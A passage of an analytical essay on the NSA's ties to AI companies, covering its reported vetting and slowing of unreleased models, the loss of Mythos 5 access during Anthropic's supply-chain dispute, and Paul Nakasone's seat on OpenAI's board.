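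By the end of the year, the NSA had more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or mention Nakasone.

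The NSA also wants to use AI in its own work. In September its cybersecurity chief said tasks that took analysts days or weeks would be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The chief may have been thinking mainly of logs and malicious software, but a tool that sorts records quickly is equally useful on intercepted messages, a use Schneier predicted in 2023. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used OpenAI's models for this.

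### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA did have access to a model from Anthropic. In June 2026, while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, though other parts apparently kept it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, linked the loss to the dispute, while Defense One, in its headline for the same story, attributed it to limits imposed by the White House. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, after receiving an export control directive that cited "national security authorities".

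Parts of the NSA were using Anthropic's model even though Anthropic had no former NSA director on its board, had refused the Pentagon's terms, and had been called a security risk by the Pentagon. OpenAI had a former NSA director on its board and a good relationship with the Pentagon, but its published terms excluded the NSA. This comparison suggests that a board seat was not the way to get a model into the agency.

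The comparison is imperfect because it sets what journalists learned about Anthropic against what OpenAI chose to publish about itself. The NSA might have a classified agreement with OpenAI, or have made one since March. The Anthropic case still shows that the agency can get a leading model without an ally on the supplier's board. Nakasone's presence might have made a deal harder for OpenAI to announce, because critics would have treated the deal as proof of what Snowden had said.

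Even if the government gained no access to OpenAI's data or models, Nakasone's influence could show in a smaller decision. VandeHei reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them agreed. If OpenAI's directors discussed the request, they would have had good reason to ask Nakasone, who had run the government's main codebreaking agency, whether to comply. His advice might have been excellent, but he would have shared the NSA's view of the danger, and the other directors would have had little independent knowledge with which to question it.
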